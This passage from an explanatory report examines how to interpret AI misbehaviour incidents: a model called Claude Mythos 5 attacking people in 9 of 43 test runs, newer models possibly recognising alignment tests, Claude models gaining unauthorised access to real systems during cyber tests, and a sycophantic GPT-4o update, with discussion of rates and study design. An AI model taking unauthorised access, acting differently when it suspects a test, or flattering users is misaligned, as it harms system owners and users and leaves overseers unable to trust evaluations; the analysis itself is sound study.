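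It is hard to tell whether retraining has worked. In the simulated scenarios, the three newer Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of its runs. The newer models may have become better aligned, or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

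### Why these cases do not give a rate

The 9 runs out of 43 (21%) don't show how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use, because AISI had removed the safeguards and set tasks with no apparent solution. Even under the same test conditions, 43 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. The 60% from the simulated scenarios has a similar limitation, because the researchers designed those scenarios to tempt a model into this kind of attack.

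*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes separate cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to one in 120 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, the rate is one in 2.3 million. These rates do not apply to customers' use, because the scans covered Anthropic's own tests and training.

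There is no count of sycophancy failures. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its release tests did not measure sycophancy, so milder cases could have passed unnoticed. The April update became a known failure because it was bad enough for people to notice within days.

Two well-documented incidents also can't show which diagnosis fits most failures. Investigators chose to study these cases because they were serious, and the companies and AISI decided how much evidence to publish. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers would have to define a failure in advance, draw a random sample from ordinary use and find out how many failures their method misses. They could then have several people, working independently, apply each diagnosis to the same cases, and check whether the remedies based on each diagnosis worked.
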